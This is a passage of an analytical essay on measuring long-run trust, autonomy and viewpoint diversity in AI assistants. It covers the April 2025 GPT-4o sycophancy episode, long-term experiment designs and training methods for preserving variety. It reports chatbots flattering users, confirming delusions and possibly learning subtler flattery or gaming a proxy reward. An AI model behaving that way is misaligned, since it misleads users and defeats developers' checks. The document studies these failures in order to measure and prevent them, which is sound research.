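where r is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a check takes two minutes and an uncaught mistake costs an hour. Checking then pays if more than one answer in 30 is wrong. A user should check an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and can stop once an update raises that to 98%. If a later update brings it back down to 90%, the user should start checking again, and reviewers can measure how long that takes.

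A second measure is the share of right answers that a person accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. People who accept everything or reject everything score zero. Someone who accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones scores 70 points. Reviewers have to know which answers were wrong, so they usually need to plant some mistakes, with the safeguards described for the office figures.

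Thumbs-up ratings don't measure long-run trust well. People often rate an answer before acting on it, and many never leave a rating. Users can also approve of answers that are bad for them, as they did in potentially disempowering conversations with Claude.

Return visits are also a poor measure of trust. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. But people also return out of habit or dependence. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that appreciation and use surged when people felt that an assistant let them do more, and that errors then did little to reduce either. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people about hallucinations, which are false statements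 that a model presents as fact. Of the participants, 31% reported a significant loss of trust, though some of them probably lost it during the survey, when they saw an example. Only two participants reported using the tools less, so a developer who tracked only return visits would have missed almost all of that loss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users did well on nearly every check OpenAI ran. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describe it in detail. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

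OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

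| Check before launch | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on sessions with the model | Some felt that it was slightly off |
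| Small user trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

The two accounts differ about the expert testers. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable numbers, and it went with the numbers.

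The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Complaints came immediately. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Comparing the April model with its predecessor therefore understates how sycophantic the April model was.

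OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Some of the changes are easy to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress, and published results from new evaluation sets in October 2025. It has since retired GPT-4o,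 according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to check. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was still improving its long-term measures. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

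### Was flattery invisible, or did nobody test for it?

The failure came mostly from the lack of a test for sycophancy. A reader can recognise gross flattery in a single answer, as users did immediately. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI made rapid progress once it had its own sycophancy score. Adversarial search on single outputs could have caught the problem if someone had asked the searchers to look for flattery and had taken their objections seriously.

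A flattery test is less useful for praise that might be deserved. Suppose half of a writer's drafts are strong, and a chatbot praises 95% of the strong drafts and 90% of the weak ones. When it praises a draft, the chance that the draft is strong is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%,

which is barely more than the writer knew before asking. A chatbot that praised 90% of strong drafts and 20% of weak ones would raise the chance to 82%. No single reply would show the difference, but reviewers can measure it in an afternoon by submitting a batch of drafts whose quality they already know.

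Finding out how users respond to the praise takes months. They may discount it, go on believing it, or stop listening to the chatbot's criticism as well. The April update is good evidence that immediate approval can favour the wrong version, but it reached the general public too briefly, for only a few days, to show much about any of these responses.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 release, raises an objection to relying on the new test. Training against obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice. The commentary considers this an improvement in the short term but more dangerous later. GPT-4o's history gives this worry some support, since the blatantly flattering version lasted days while the milder one went back into service. Outside tests of newer models have so far been encouraging. Digital Trends reports that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce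 found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. But if flattery becomes subtler, reviewers will have to look for it more in its effects on users.

### Separating a reaction from what users learn

Comparing two versions for longer isn't enough to reveal those effects. If people who have used version B for three months behave differently from people who have used version A, they may be responding to the answers in front of them or to what the past three months taught them. Engineers at Google found a way to separate the two while studying search advertising. The original paper is Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang's *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), and the same authors explain the design in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015):

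1. Give everyone version A for a short time, to check that the groups start out alike.
2. Randomly assign people to A or B, and keep each person on the same version for months.
3. Then give both groups version A.
4. Compare the groups again. They now receive the same thing, so any remaining difference comes from their earlier experience.

Let y(now, before) be the average outcome for people who currently have one version and previously had another. During the treatment, the difference between the groups is

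y(B, B) − y(A, A) = immediate reaction + learned effect,

and in the final period it is

y(A, B) − y(A, A) = learned effect.

Hohnhold and colleagues report that they couldn't simply watch the first difference change over time, because learned effects are often much smaller than immediate ones, and the immediate ones shift with the season and with other product updates. They found it practically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

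With this design, nobody can measure the learned effect until the treatment ends. Google therefore added a third group. Each day it drew a new random sample from a large pool of users who normally received version A, and gave them B for that day only. Comparing the long-term B group with this sample gives y(B, B) − y(B, A), which measures the learned effect while it is still developing.

The effect that interested Google was "ads blindness", in which people learn to ignore advertisements. The opposite, "ads sightedness", also occurs. Across ten changes to the advertising system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve,

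learned effect after t weeks = final effect × (1 − e^(−t/k)),

where k sets the speed and was similar for all ten changes. If k were six weeks, for example, a two-week test would capture 28% of the final effect and a twelve-week test 86%. Google's treatments usually lasted about three months. The quality of the advertisements mattered most: after seeing good ones, people became more willing to click. Google changed how it ranked advertisements in 2011 to take account of this, and over two years it cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business, although a short test might have favoured showing more.

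A user who clicks on an advertisement trusts, in a small way, that the page behind it is worth a visit. The comparison with assistants is reasonable but loose, because Google could count clicks automatically, while someone studying trust in an assistant has to find out whether its answers were right.

Other companies have also found that short tests can badly underestimate slow effects. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, a music service, and kept each listener at the same level for 21 months. The effect on listening was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested. When they estimated the effects from ordinary usage records, without using the random assignment, the results were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Their trial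 had no common final period, so it measured the total long-run effect but did not isolate what listeners learned.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied similar logic to AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03). The groups still differed two weeks after both had resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02), so current access can't explain that later difference. However, participants knew which group they were in, and neither p-value is far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The study measured loneliness, but the same design would work for trust.

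### A short test and a long test that disagree

Suppose a developer has two chatbots, one flattering and one candid, that advise people on whether a document is ready to send. The developer randomly assigns each user to one of them for twelve weeks, then gives everyone the candid one for two more weeks. The candid chatbot's advice is right 80% of the time. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Period | Measure | Flattering group | Candid group |
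|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Answers rated thumbs-up | 85% | 78% |
| Week 12 | Answers rated thumbs-up | 80% | 79% |
| Weeks 13–14, all candid | Right advice followed | 60% | 80% |
| Weeks 13–14, all candid | Wrong advice followed | 35% | 30% |

A one-week test favours the flattering chatbot by seven points, but the long test favours the candid version by 17. People make a good decision when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice. In the final period, the candid group does so in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 78% of cases, and the flattering group in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 65% = 61%. Three months of praise have led the flattering group to take the chatbot less seriously and ignore much of its justified criticism.

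Some of that gap might come from the switch, because people who are used to praise may resent losing it. The developer could ignore data from the first few days after the switch. A better check is to randomly assign half of each group to finish on each version. If the group that started with the flattering version makes worse decisions with both versions, a reaction to the switch is a less likely explanation.

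A difference of 17 points is easy to detect. With one decision per person, about 110 people in each group would give an 80% chance of finding it. Detecting a difference of two points with the same probability would take about 7,000 people in each group.

### How trust changes with use and after errors

Researchers have only recently begun to follow trust in AI assistants over time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that studies usually measure trust and reliance immediately after people use a system. It describes some exceptions, including a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time, although they recognised its imperfections.

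Other results are mixed. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, more often reported that their trust had risen after their first use and fallen after extended use (p = 0.03). Previous experience with Copilot made no significant difference. In the five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, people found the chatbot more competent and useful with each session, and told it more about themselves.

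This may be because users notice mistakes in code when the program fails, whereas bad advice about a relationship may not look bad for months, if ever. Five days is also a short time, and those users might have become more sceptical later. Neither result shows whether the change in trust was justified, since that depends on how good the code and the advice were.

People may also come to trust an assistant for some things and not others. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed users three times and found that they rated AI as increasingly reliable, while their views on data safety and on the ethics of using it changed separately. A single question about trust would not have distinguished these views. The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so the finding is tentative.

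Trust can follow reliability when people have a chance to notice mistakes. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), participants worked through a series of tasks with an AI whose explanations were sometimes deliberately misleading. The more misleading explanations people detected in a row, the less they trusted the next explanation (a rank correlation of −0.28). Longer runs of correct explanations had the opposite effect (0.32). These correlations are moderate and come from a sequence of tasks rather than months of ordinary use.

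Long-run trust also depends on what happens after an error. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that trust recovered more when a social chatbot corrected its own factual error than when the correction came from outside. Some participants who saw an outside correction decided that the chatbot's earlier friendliness had been manipulative. Even with self-correction, some people's trust didn't fully recover. That may be reasonable, because a system that has just made an error may deserve less trust than before. If a developer rewarded any apology that restored trust, the resulting chatbot could apologise well but keep making the same mistake.

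Trust may be much harder to repair after repeated errors than after a single one. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised for scripted failures on construction-style tasks. After one failure, 90% of people were willing to let it try again, but after two, only 63% were. The experiment was short and used a physical robot, so the percentages may not carry over to chatbots, but the drop is still a good reason to test assistants with several errors spread over time.

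### Pitfalls in long-run trials

People who lose trust in an assistant may stop using it, which leaves the trial with those who still trust it. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, show how this can mislead. They used click records from 41,768 users of an online service to simulate a change that raised clicks on advertisements at first but drove people away. A one-week test found a gain of 0.32. Among the users who stayed, the estimated long-run effect was 0.02, so the change looked harmless. But the expected total number of clicks per user before they left fell by 0.70.

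Researchers should therefore try to include everyone they originally assigned, and pay dropouts to complete the final test. Suppose 30% of the flattering group quit before week 13, and the rest make good decisions 78% of the time, the same rate as the candid group. If the researchers can't reach those who quit, the whole group's rate could be from 55% to 85%. They should report that range, along with how many people left each group.

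Models also change during a trial. If the developer updates both versions in week 6, users will have learned about two systems, and the result may not apply to either. Facebook addressed this problem in its own product with a holdout group. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes this group as users who receive none of the changes under test, so that the company can measure the changes' combined long-term effect. An AI developer could keep a small group on an old model, though it would have to give them any urgent safety fix. An update can also make a well-founded level of trust out of date. Someone who learned last year that an assistant was bad at arithmetic may still be doing sums by hand long after it has become reliable.

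Memory creates a problem that Google's advertising experiments didn't have. If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, two people who receive the same model in the final period may still get different answers, because one assistant has notes from three months of flattering its user. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Researchers can isolate what users have learned by turning memory off for everyone in the final period. If they leave it on, they measure the combined effect of what the user and the assistant have learned, which may be closer to what happens in ordinary use.

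Finally, one system's failures can lower trust in others. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* provides an analogy from three natural experiments with 10 million visitors to Yahoo's front page. Intrusive advertisements there reduced traffic to Yahoo itself by as much as 6%, and the reduction continued over sixty days. Users might similarly blame AI assistants in general for one assistant's flattery.

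Spillover of this kind makes a trial understate the loss of trust. If news of a flattering chatbot lowers trust by 10 points among its users and by 6 points in the comparison group, the trial will show a loss of only 4 points. Researchers can look for a sudden fall in the comparison group's trust when bad news breaks. They can also have both groups finish with a task on another company's assistant. If the flattering chatbot's users reject more of that assistant's correct answers than the comparison group does, the loss of trust has spread beyond the product that caused it.

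## Adding these goods to the objective

When reviewers find that a chatbot gives everyone the same view, or that its users have stopped making their own decisions, the developer has to decide what to change. Scoring the missing views higher won't reliably restore diversity, because no fixed score for single outputs can measure diversity. Developers have six main alternatives, which suit different goods.

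| Route | Goods it suits | Main advantage | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score sets of outputs | Diversity | Rewards the good where it occurs | Answers differ only in style |
| Change the reward as the policy changes | Diversity | Works with ordinary training methods | Variety of wording replaces variety of views |
| Stay close to a broader model or match a target | Diversity | Tests on language models show gains in accuracy too | Can't restore what the model never produces |
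| Train on delayed outcomes | Autonomy, trust, a person's epistemic health | Counts harm that appears months later | A quicker substitute drifts away from the outcome |
| Write principles | All four, within a conversation | Covers cases that nobody has measured | Lectures and false balance |
| Leave the good out and check it separately | All four | Training can't exploit the measure | Problems come to light late |

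### Scoring a set of answers

Suppose a developer samples ten answers about compulsory voting, and nine argue in favour and one against. The developer scores the batch by the share of pairs that disagree. Nine of the 45 pairs do, so the batch scores 0.2. But training raises or lowers the probability of each answer separately, so the developer has to divide this score among the ten answers.

The simplest method gives all ten answers the full 0.2. Over many batches, training would still move in the right direction, because batches with more dissenting answers score higher. But it would be slow, because the nine repetitive answers in each batch get the same reward as the one that dissents.

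A more efficient method credits each answer with the difference it makes, which is the batch's score minus the score of the other nine answers. Without the dissenting answer, the score would be 0, so that answer gets 0.2. Without one of the nine answers that agree, 8 of the remaining 36 pairs would disagree, for a score of 0.222, so each of the nine gets −0.022. In a batch that splits five to five, removing any answer leaves the score at 0.556, so no answer gets a bonus. An answer's credit therefore depends on the other answers in the batch and can't be calculated by scoring each output alone.

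*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to simulated bodies that learn to move. The researchers train several policies together and reward each one for moving its typical behaviour further from that of its nearest neighbour. Each policy must also achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best task score. Training puts more weight on the task when a policy falls below this floor, and more on variety when it rises above it. A two-legged figure rewarded for standing learned to do so on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread and while stamping.

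One version also limits how different the policies become. It multiplies the variety reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the current distance and ℓ₀ is the target distance. Seven-eighths of the reward remains at half the target distance, and none remains at the full distance. For a chatbot, a quality floor would discourage bad arguments, and a target distance would stop training from favouring ever stranger ones.

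The harder problem is measuring how different two answers are. A simulated body has joints with measurable positions and speeds, but nobody has an equally clear measure for arguments. If a developer uses embedding similarity, training can raise the score by changing the style of the answers but not their content.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this problem by using tasks in which a program can tell whether two correct solutions differ. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on answers that a program can check.) They compared several existing ways to encourage variety in language models. One called GAPO, which takes account of the group of answers sampled together, reached 2.9 times the effective number of solutions on one kind of planning problem. But none of the existing methods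 produced consistent gains across all five kinds of task.

The developer also has to choose the right set of outputs to score together. If the score rewards variety within a list of ten arguments for one user, the chatbot may give every user the same ten.

### Letting the reward follow the policy

A developer who knows how often a chatbot gives each view can reward rare views directly. To raise entropy, the developer adds a bonus of −ln p to each view's score, where p is the view's current probability.

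Suppose the two views score equally and the chatbot gives view 1 in 90% of its answers. The bonuses are 0.105 for view 1 and 2.303 for view 2. One standard update multiplies each probability by exp(step size × reward) and then rescales the results to add up to one. With a step size of 0.5,

view 1: 0.9 × exp(0.5 × 0.105) = 0.949
view 2: 0.1 × exp(0.5 × 2.303) = 0.316.

Dividing both by their total of 1.265 gives a 75/25 policy. The bonuses are now 0.288 and 1.386, so the next update is smaller and gives a policy of about 63/37. At 50/50 the bonuses are equal and the policy stops changing. If the developer had instead given view 2 a fixed bonus of 2.2, training would have kept favouring it after it became common, until it had almost replaced view 1.

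Even with the bonus, the best policy gives lower-scoring views less often. If the developer multiplies the bonus by a weight α, the probability of each view is proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the view's score. This is the earlier formula for a penalised policy, with a starting model that gives every view equally often. If view 1 scores 0.1 higher than view 2 and α is 0.02, view 2 again falls to 0.7% of answers. If α is 0.5, view 2 appears in 45% of answers.

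The bonus also has to reward rare views rather than rare texts. Suppose a chatbot gives view 1 in 90% of its answers, using 900 equally common wordings, and view 2 in the other 10%, using 10 equally common wordings. Each wording of view 1 then has a probability of 0.1%, and each wording of view 2 has a probability of 1%. A bonus for rare texts gives 6.9 to a wording of view 1 and 4.6 to a wording of view 2. Training on that bonus alone would make all 910 wordings equally common, which would make the answers more varied in wording but raise view 1's share to 98.9%.

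The entropy bonus is one case of a more general result. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study objectives that depend on how often a system reaches each situation and takes each action there. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence.) Their method works when the objective is to minimise a *convex* function of those frequencies. This means that the function's value for a mix of two policies is never higher than the corresponding average of its values for the two. Negative entropy is convex, so maximising entropy qualifies. The method repeats three steps:

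1. Average the frequencies of all the policies trained so far.
2. Reward each action according to how much doing more of it would improve the objective at that average.
3. Train a new policy on this reward, using any standard method.

Under suitable conditions, the average of the policies approaches the best possible result, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K after K rounds. The guarantee does not cover the last policy. Suppose each round finds the exact policy with the highest reward. Starting from the 90/10 policy, the reward is higher for view 2, so the second policy always gives view 2. The average is then 45% view 1, which makes the next reward higher for view 1, so the third policy always gives view 1. View 1's average share goes from 45% to 63%, 48% and 58%, and slowly settles at half, but every policy after the first gives only one view. A developer who used this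 version would have to keep the old policies and choose one at random for each user. Smaller updates, like the one from 90/10 to 75/25, avoid the problem in this example.

The method can also find the best policy for some objectives that Skalse and Abate showed a single fixed reward can't capture, such as raising the lowest of several scores.

### Staying close to a broader model

Developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, but the standard penalty does little to stop a view from disappearing. Suppose the starting model is split evenly between views 1 and 2, and training shifts the split to 99.3% and 0.7%. The standard penalty is 0.65 before the developer multiplies it by a chosen strength, and losing view 2 completely would raise it only to 0.69. Forward KL, which swaps the two models in the formula, is 1.79 for the same change and grows without limit as view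 2 disappears.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested forward KL and a related penalty on mathematics and database queries. They sampled several answers to each question from the starting model, then penalised the model for losing its original answers only on questions it nearly always got right. This left it free to explore on the rest. Their method beat GRPO, a widely used way of training on checkable answers, both on the first attempt and when one correct answer among several attempts counted as a success. Models trained with the standard penalty or no penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

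Success over several attempts is an indirect measure of diversity, because a model can also improve it by becoming more accurate. The solutions themselves provide more direct evidence. Training with the standard penalty produced a single style of solution, while training with forward KL kept several.

A developer can also choose a target distribution and train the model to match it. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sample a group of answers and set a target share for each, proportional to exp(r/α). They penalise the squared difference between these shares and the model's relative preference for each answer. Two equally good answers in the group have equal targets, even if the model strongly prefers one. On puzzles with many valid solutions but few excellent ones, such as finding a short route through several cities, the method achieved an average solution quality of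 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. It also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0%. The researchers treat the better solutions as a sign that the model kept exploring, which is again indirect evidence of diversity.

Matching a target within a group can't help a view that the group doesn't contain. If view 2 has fallen to 0.7% of answers, a group of 16 includes it only about 11% of the time.

d'Aliberti and colleagues address this problem by storing the first correct example of each different solution that the model finds. They regularly train on the stored examples, giving each one equal weight, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. They measured diversity directly, as the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. For one model with three billion parameters, ordinary training reduced diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons. In tests on a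 smaller model, their method solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than a standard method did, and its effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high.

When the researchers replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, overall accuracy was about the same but diversity was lower, so equal weighting seems to matter for diversity. Making the standard penalties strong enough to keep as much diversity as equally weighted replay lowered accuracy on average. But on two kinds of task, the starting model was already so varied that the penalty worked better than replay. A developer should therefore measure the starting model's diversity before choosing a method.

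A highly accurate model can still give answers with little diversity. In the same study, d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models on problems with up to 355 solutions and found an effective number of solutions below 1.5. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one set of puzzles correctly all 1,024 times, but 95.1% of pairs of its answers to the same puzzle were identical.

These studies are strong evidence that training can preserve variety without making answers less accurate. The evidence is weaker for political or moral views, because no program can check whether arguments are distinct and acceptable. d'Aliberti and colleagues also warn that an additional solution may be risky or costly even if it passes the check.

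Someone also has to choose the target. If 80% of the public favour compulsory voting, a chatbot could match that split, present both sides equally often or weight arguments by their quality. Each choice gives some views more exposure than another choice would, and training data can't determine which is fair.

On a factual question, spreading answers evenly would create false balance. Even with a moderate entropy bonus, weighted at 0.5, the chatbot gives a false answer 12% of the time if the correct answer scores one point more. Developers should therefore reward diversity only among answers that have passed an accuracy check.

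### Training on delayed outcomes

The methods described so far compare answers to the same question, so they don't measure what happens to one person over months. To train for autonomy or long-run trust, a developer needs a reward based on later outcomes. Suppose a pupil receives 300 answers from a tutoring chatbot before an exam. The exam produces one result, and the developer has to work out how much each answer contributed to it.

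Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and each answer is one step, an exam 300 answers away counts for 5% of its value. Training would then favour a finished solution that pleases the pupil today over a hint that helps in the exam. Raising γ to 0.9977 preserves half the exam's value, but the exam result also depends on the other 299 answers, the teacher and how well the pupil slept.

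Developers can learn more by comparing versions of the chatbot than by attributing results to individual answers. Suppose each pupil asks 300 questions, each finished solution lowers the exam result by 0.1 points compared with a hint, the effects add up, and results have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the chatbot chooses at random between a hint and a solution for every question, pupils receive similar numbers of solutions, so researchers need about 2,350 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they instead randomly assign half the pupils to a version that gives solutions 60% of the time and half to one that gives them 40% of the time, the groups differ by an average of 60 solutions and 6 points, and about 200 pupils are enough.

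Comparing two versions doesn't show which answers caused the harm, and the developer may have replaced both by the time the exam results arrive. The finding is still useful if it concerns a type of answer that later versions also produce, such as finished solutions.

To avoid waiting for exam results, a developer could train a second model to predict them from early signs, such as whether a pupil tries the next problem alone, and use the prediction as the chatbot's reward. But training on this reward can make the predictions less accurate. For example, the chatbot might set easier problems, which would lead pupils to attempt more of them while learning less. The developer would need to keep comparing predictions with real exam results, and stop using the predictor if the two diverged.

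Self-reported outcomes carry another risk, because a chatbot can raise satisfaction by changing what people want, as the warmer chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A developer that rewarded satisfaction after six months might therefore reward dependence as well as good service. A chatbot can less easily influence unaided tests, or goals that users wrote down before they began.

Training on delayed outcomes is least practical for the epistemic health of groups. A company with 20 offices gets 20 results from a year-long trial. It can use those results to choose between two versions of an assistant, but they are far too few to train a model.

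### Writing principles

A developer can write a principle about a good without having a way to measure it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and guides their training, touches on all four goods.

Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's autonomy, meaning their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help to learn. Trust should depend on how reliable a source is, as it does with a good encyclopedia.

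According to the constitution, Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to help people weigh evidence for themselves and to avoid "a homogenization of views". On political questions, Claude should remain factually accurate and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, a condition that guards against false balance. Under the constitution, giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy is also a breach of honesty. Companies that build products on Claude can turn off the default of presenting balanced perspectives, for example to let users practise debating.

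OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) refers to the hundreds of millions of people its models serve and aims to maximise users' autonomy. It lets users and developers override many default behaviours and acknowledges that model behaviour alone can't address every risk. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI included the principle "Seek the truth together", under which models should not steer users with an agenda. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes on relationships with teenagers, false premises and a model's own limits, but none on autonomy or political balance.

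Principles are inherently weak at protecting diversity because a model applies them within one conversation, usually without knowing what other users have received. The constitution asks the model to imagine everyone who might send a message, but this exercise can still lead to one best answer for all of them. Anthropic applies it mainly to requests that could be misused, such as a question about which household chemicals form a dangerous gas.

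The companies don't claim that their models always comply. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, not a description of current behaviour. OpenAI also compared people's judgements of answers with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking produced from the Spec. People agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed more often over political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. This measures how far people support the principles as GPT-5 applies them, not how often OpenAI's models follow them.

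More relevant evidence comes from studies that weren't designed as compliance tests. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sometimes confirmed delusions in the conversations they studied, but their data are from December 2025 and are weak evidence about later models. The seven models that gave so few distinct solutions in d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests included GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models. Those tests used puzzles, which are a poor guide to political views, but the results give no reason to assume written principles make a model's answers more varied. A proper compliance test would involve giving a model many users' questions about contested subjects, keeping every answer and measuring the range of views.

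Developers who score individual answers against principles can encourage superficial compliance, such as the stock phrases that influenced Sharma and colleagues' automated grader. Stronger pressure could produce a chatbot that lectures a hungry person about independence or makes every programmer attempt a task before helping. The constitution warns against moralising, condescension and unnecessary caveats, so a developer that rewards respect for autonomy should also penalise unwanted lessons and ask users what help they wanted.

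### Leaving the good out of the objective

A developer can leave the objective unchanged and refuse to release a model that fails a separate test. For example, it could measure the effective number of views in the model's answers to 200 contested questions and block any version that scores more than 10% below a baseline. Training never rewards a high score on this test, so it can't push the model towards meaningless variety that happens to score well.

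A release limit can still fail gradually. If each new version may score 10% below the one before it, five releases can reduce the effective number by 41%. Comparing every version with the same fixed baseline prevents this. Repeated attempts can also get a bad version through. If the test wrongly passes 5% of bad versions and a developer tries 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on new questions and report how many versions it tried.

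Monitoring after release can reveal changes that no earlier test could, such as users checking fewer answers after six months. But by then the users have already been affected, and bringing back the old model won't make them check as often as they used to. Monitoring works best for harms that build slowly and can be reversed.

User choice suits autonomy well because people want different kinds of help. The concierge, collaborator and coach roles described earlier let one person delegate meals while another practises making decisions. Choice is less effective for diversity. Suppose a chatbot gives view 1 in 90% of answers by default, and 5% of users switch to a setting that divides answers evenly. View 1 still makes up 88% of all answers. Users also have little reason to switch, because each wants the best answer and gains almost nothing from making public debate slightly more varied.

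### Who is responsible

One objection to this work is that AI developers aren't responsible for aggregate goods. A newspaper doesn't have to print every opinion, because readers can buy other newspapers, and schools, libraries, courts and political parties also help keep public debate healthy. On this argument, a chatbot should give each person the best answer it can, and variety should come from competing products and people's own choices.

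The argument is strongest where people disagree about the good. A company that sets a target mix of political views has to decide which views to include and how much weight each gets, and one that trains its models to support users' autonomy has to decide which kinds of dependence are bad. Voters and users haven't given the company the authority to settle those questions for everyone, and it may be wrong. OpenAI draws a related distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, where it says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but that its models shouldn't pursue that goal on their own initiative.

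*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes researcher David Manheim's proposal that Claude serve individual users but also see itself as a "trustee of broader human interests". Under this proposal, when the two roles conflict, Claude should tell the user what collective interest is at stake and suggest ways to resolve the conflict, rather than silently put one interest first. Manheim also says that AI has no legitimate authority to decide the collective good, so Claude should help people deliberate without making the decision for them. Manheim accepts that this would make Claude less helpful in some cases and suggests that the proposal may need to wait for more capable models.

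Mowshowitz replies that such aims conflict with each other and with helpfulness. For example, broad cooperation can concentrate power, and pursuing any one aim too far can defeat the others. This is a good reason to be cautious about giving a model a general instruction to protect society, but a weaker objection to a narrow measure, such as checking whether an update has removed a reasonable view.

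A widely used default affects these goods whether or not the developer intends it to, and this is the best reply to the argument for leaving them to institutions. Suppose 40% of voters get their arguments from one assistant that favours view 1 in 90% of its answers, while everyone else hears both views equally often. View 1 makes up 66% of what voters hear. If only 1% of voters use the assistant, that share is 50.4%. A developer's influence, and its responsibility, therefore grow with the number of people who rely on its product.

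Competition reduces this influence only if rival products differ, and the evidence that they do is mixed. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that answers from two different models covered more solutions than answers from either model alone. But in Parikh's census of one-word answers, models from different companies shared many of their most common answers. Competition may therefore help with some kinds of question but do little for others, and finding out which requires measuring across companies.

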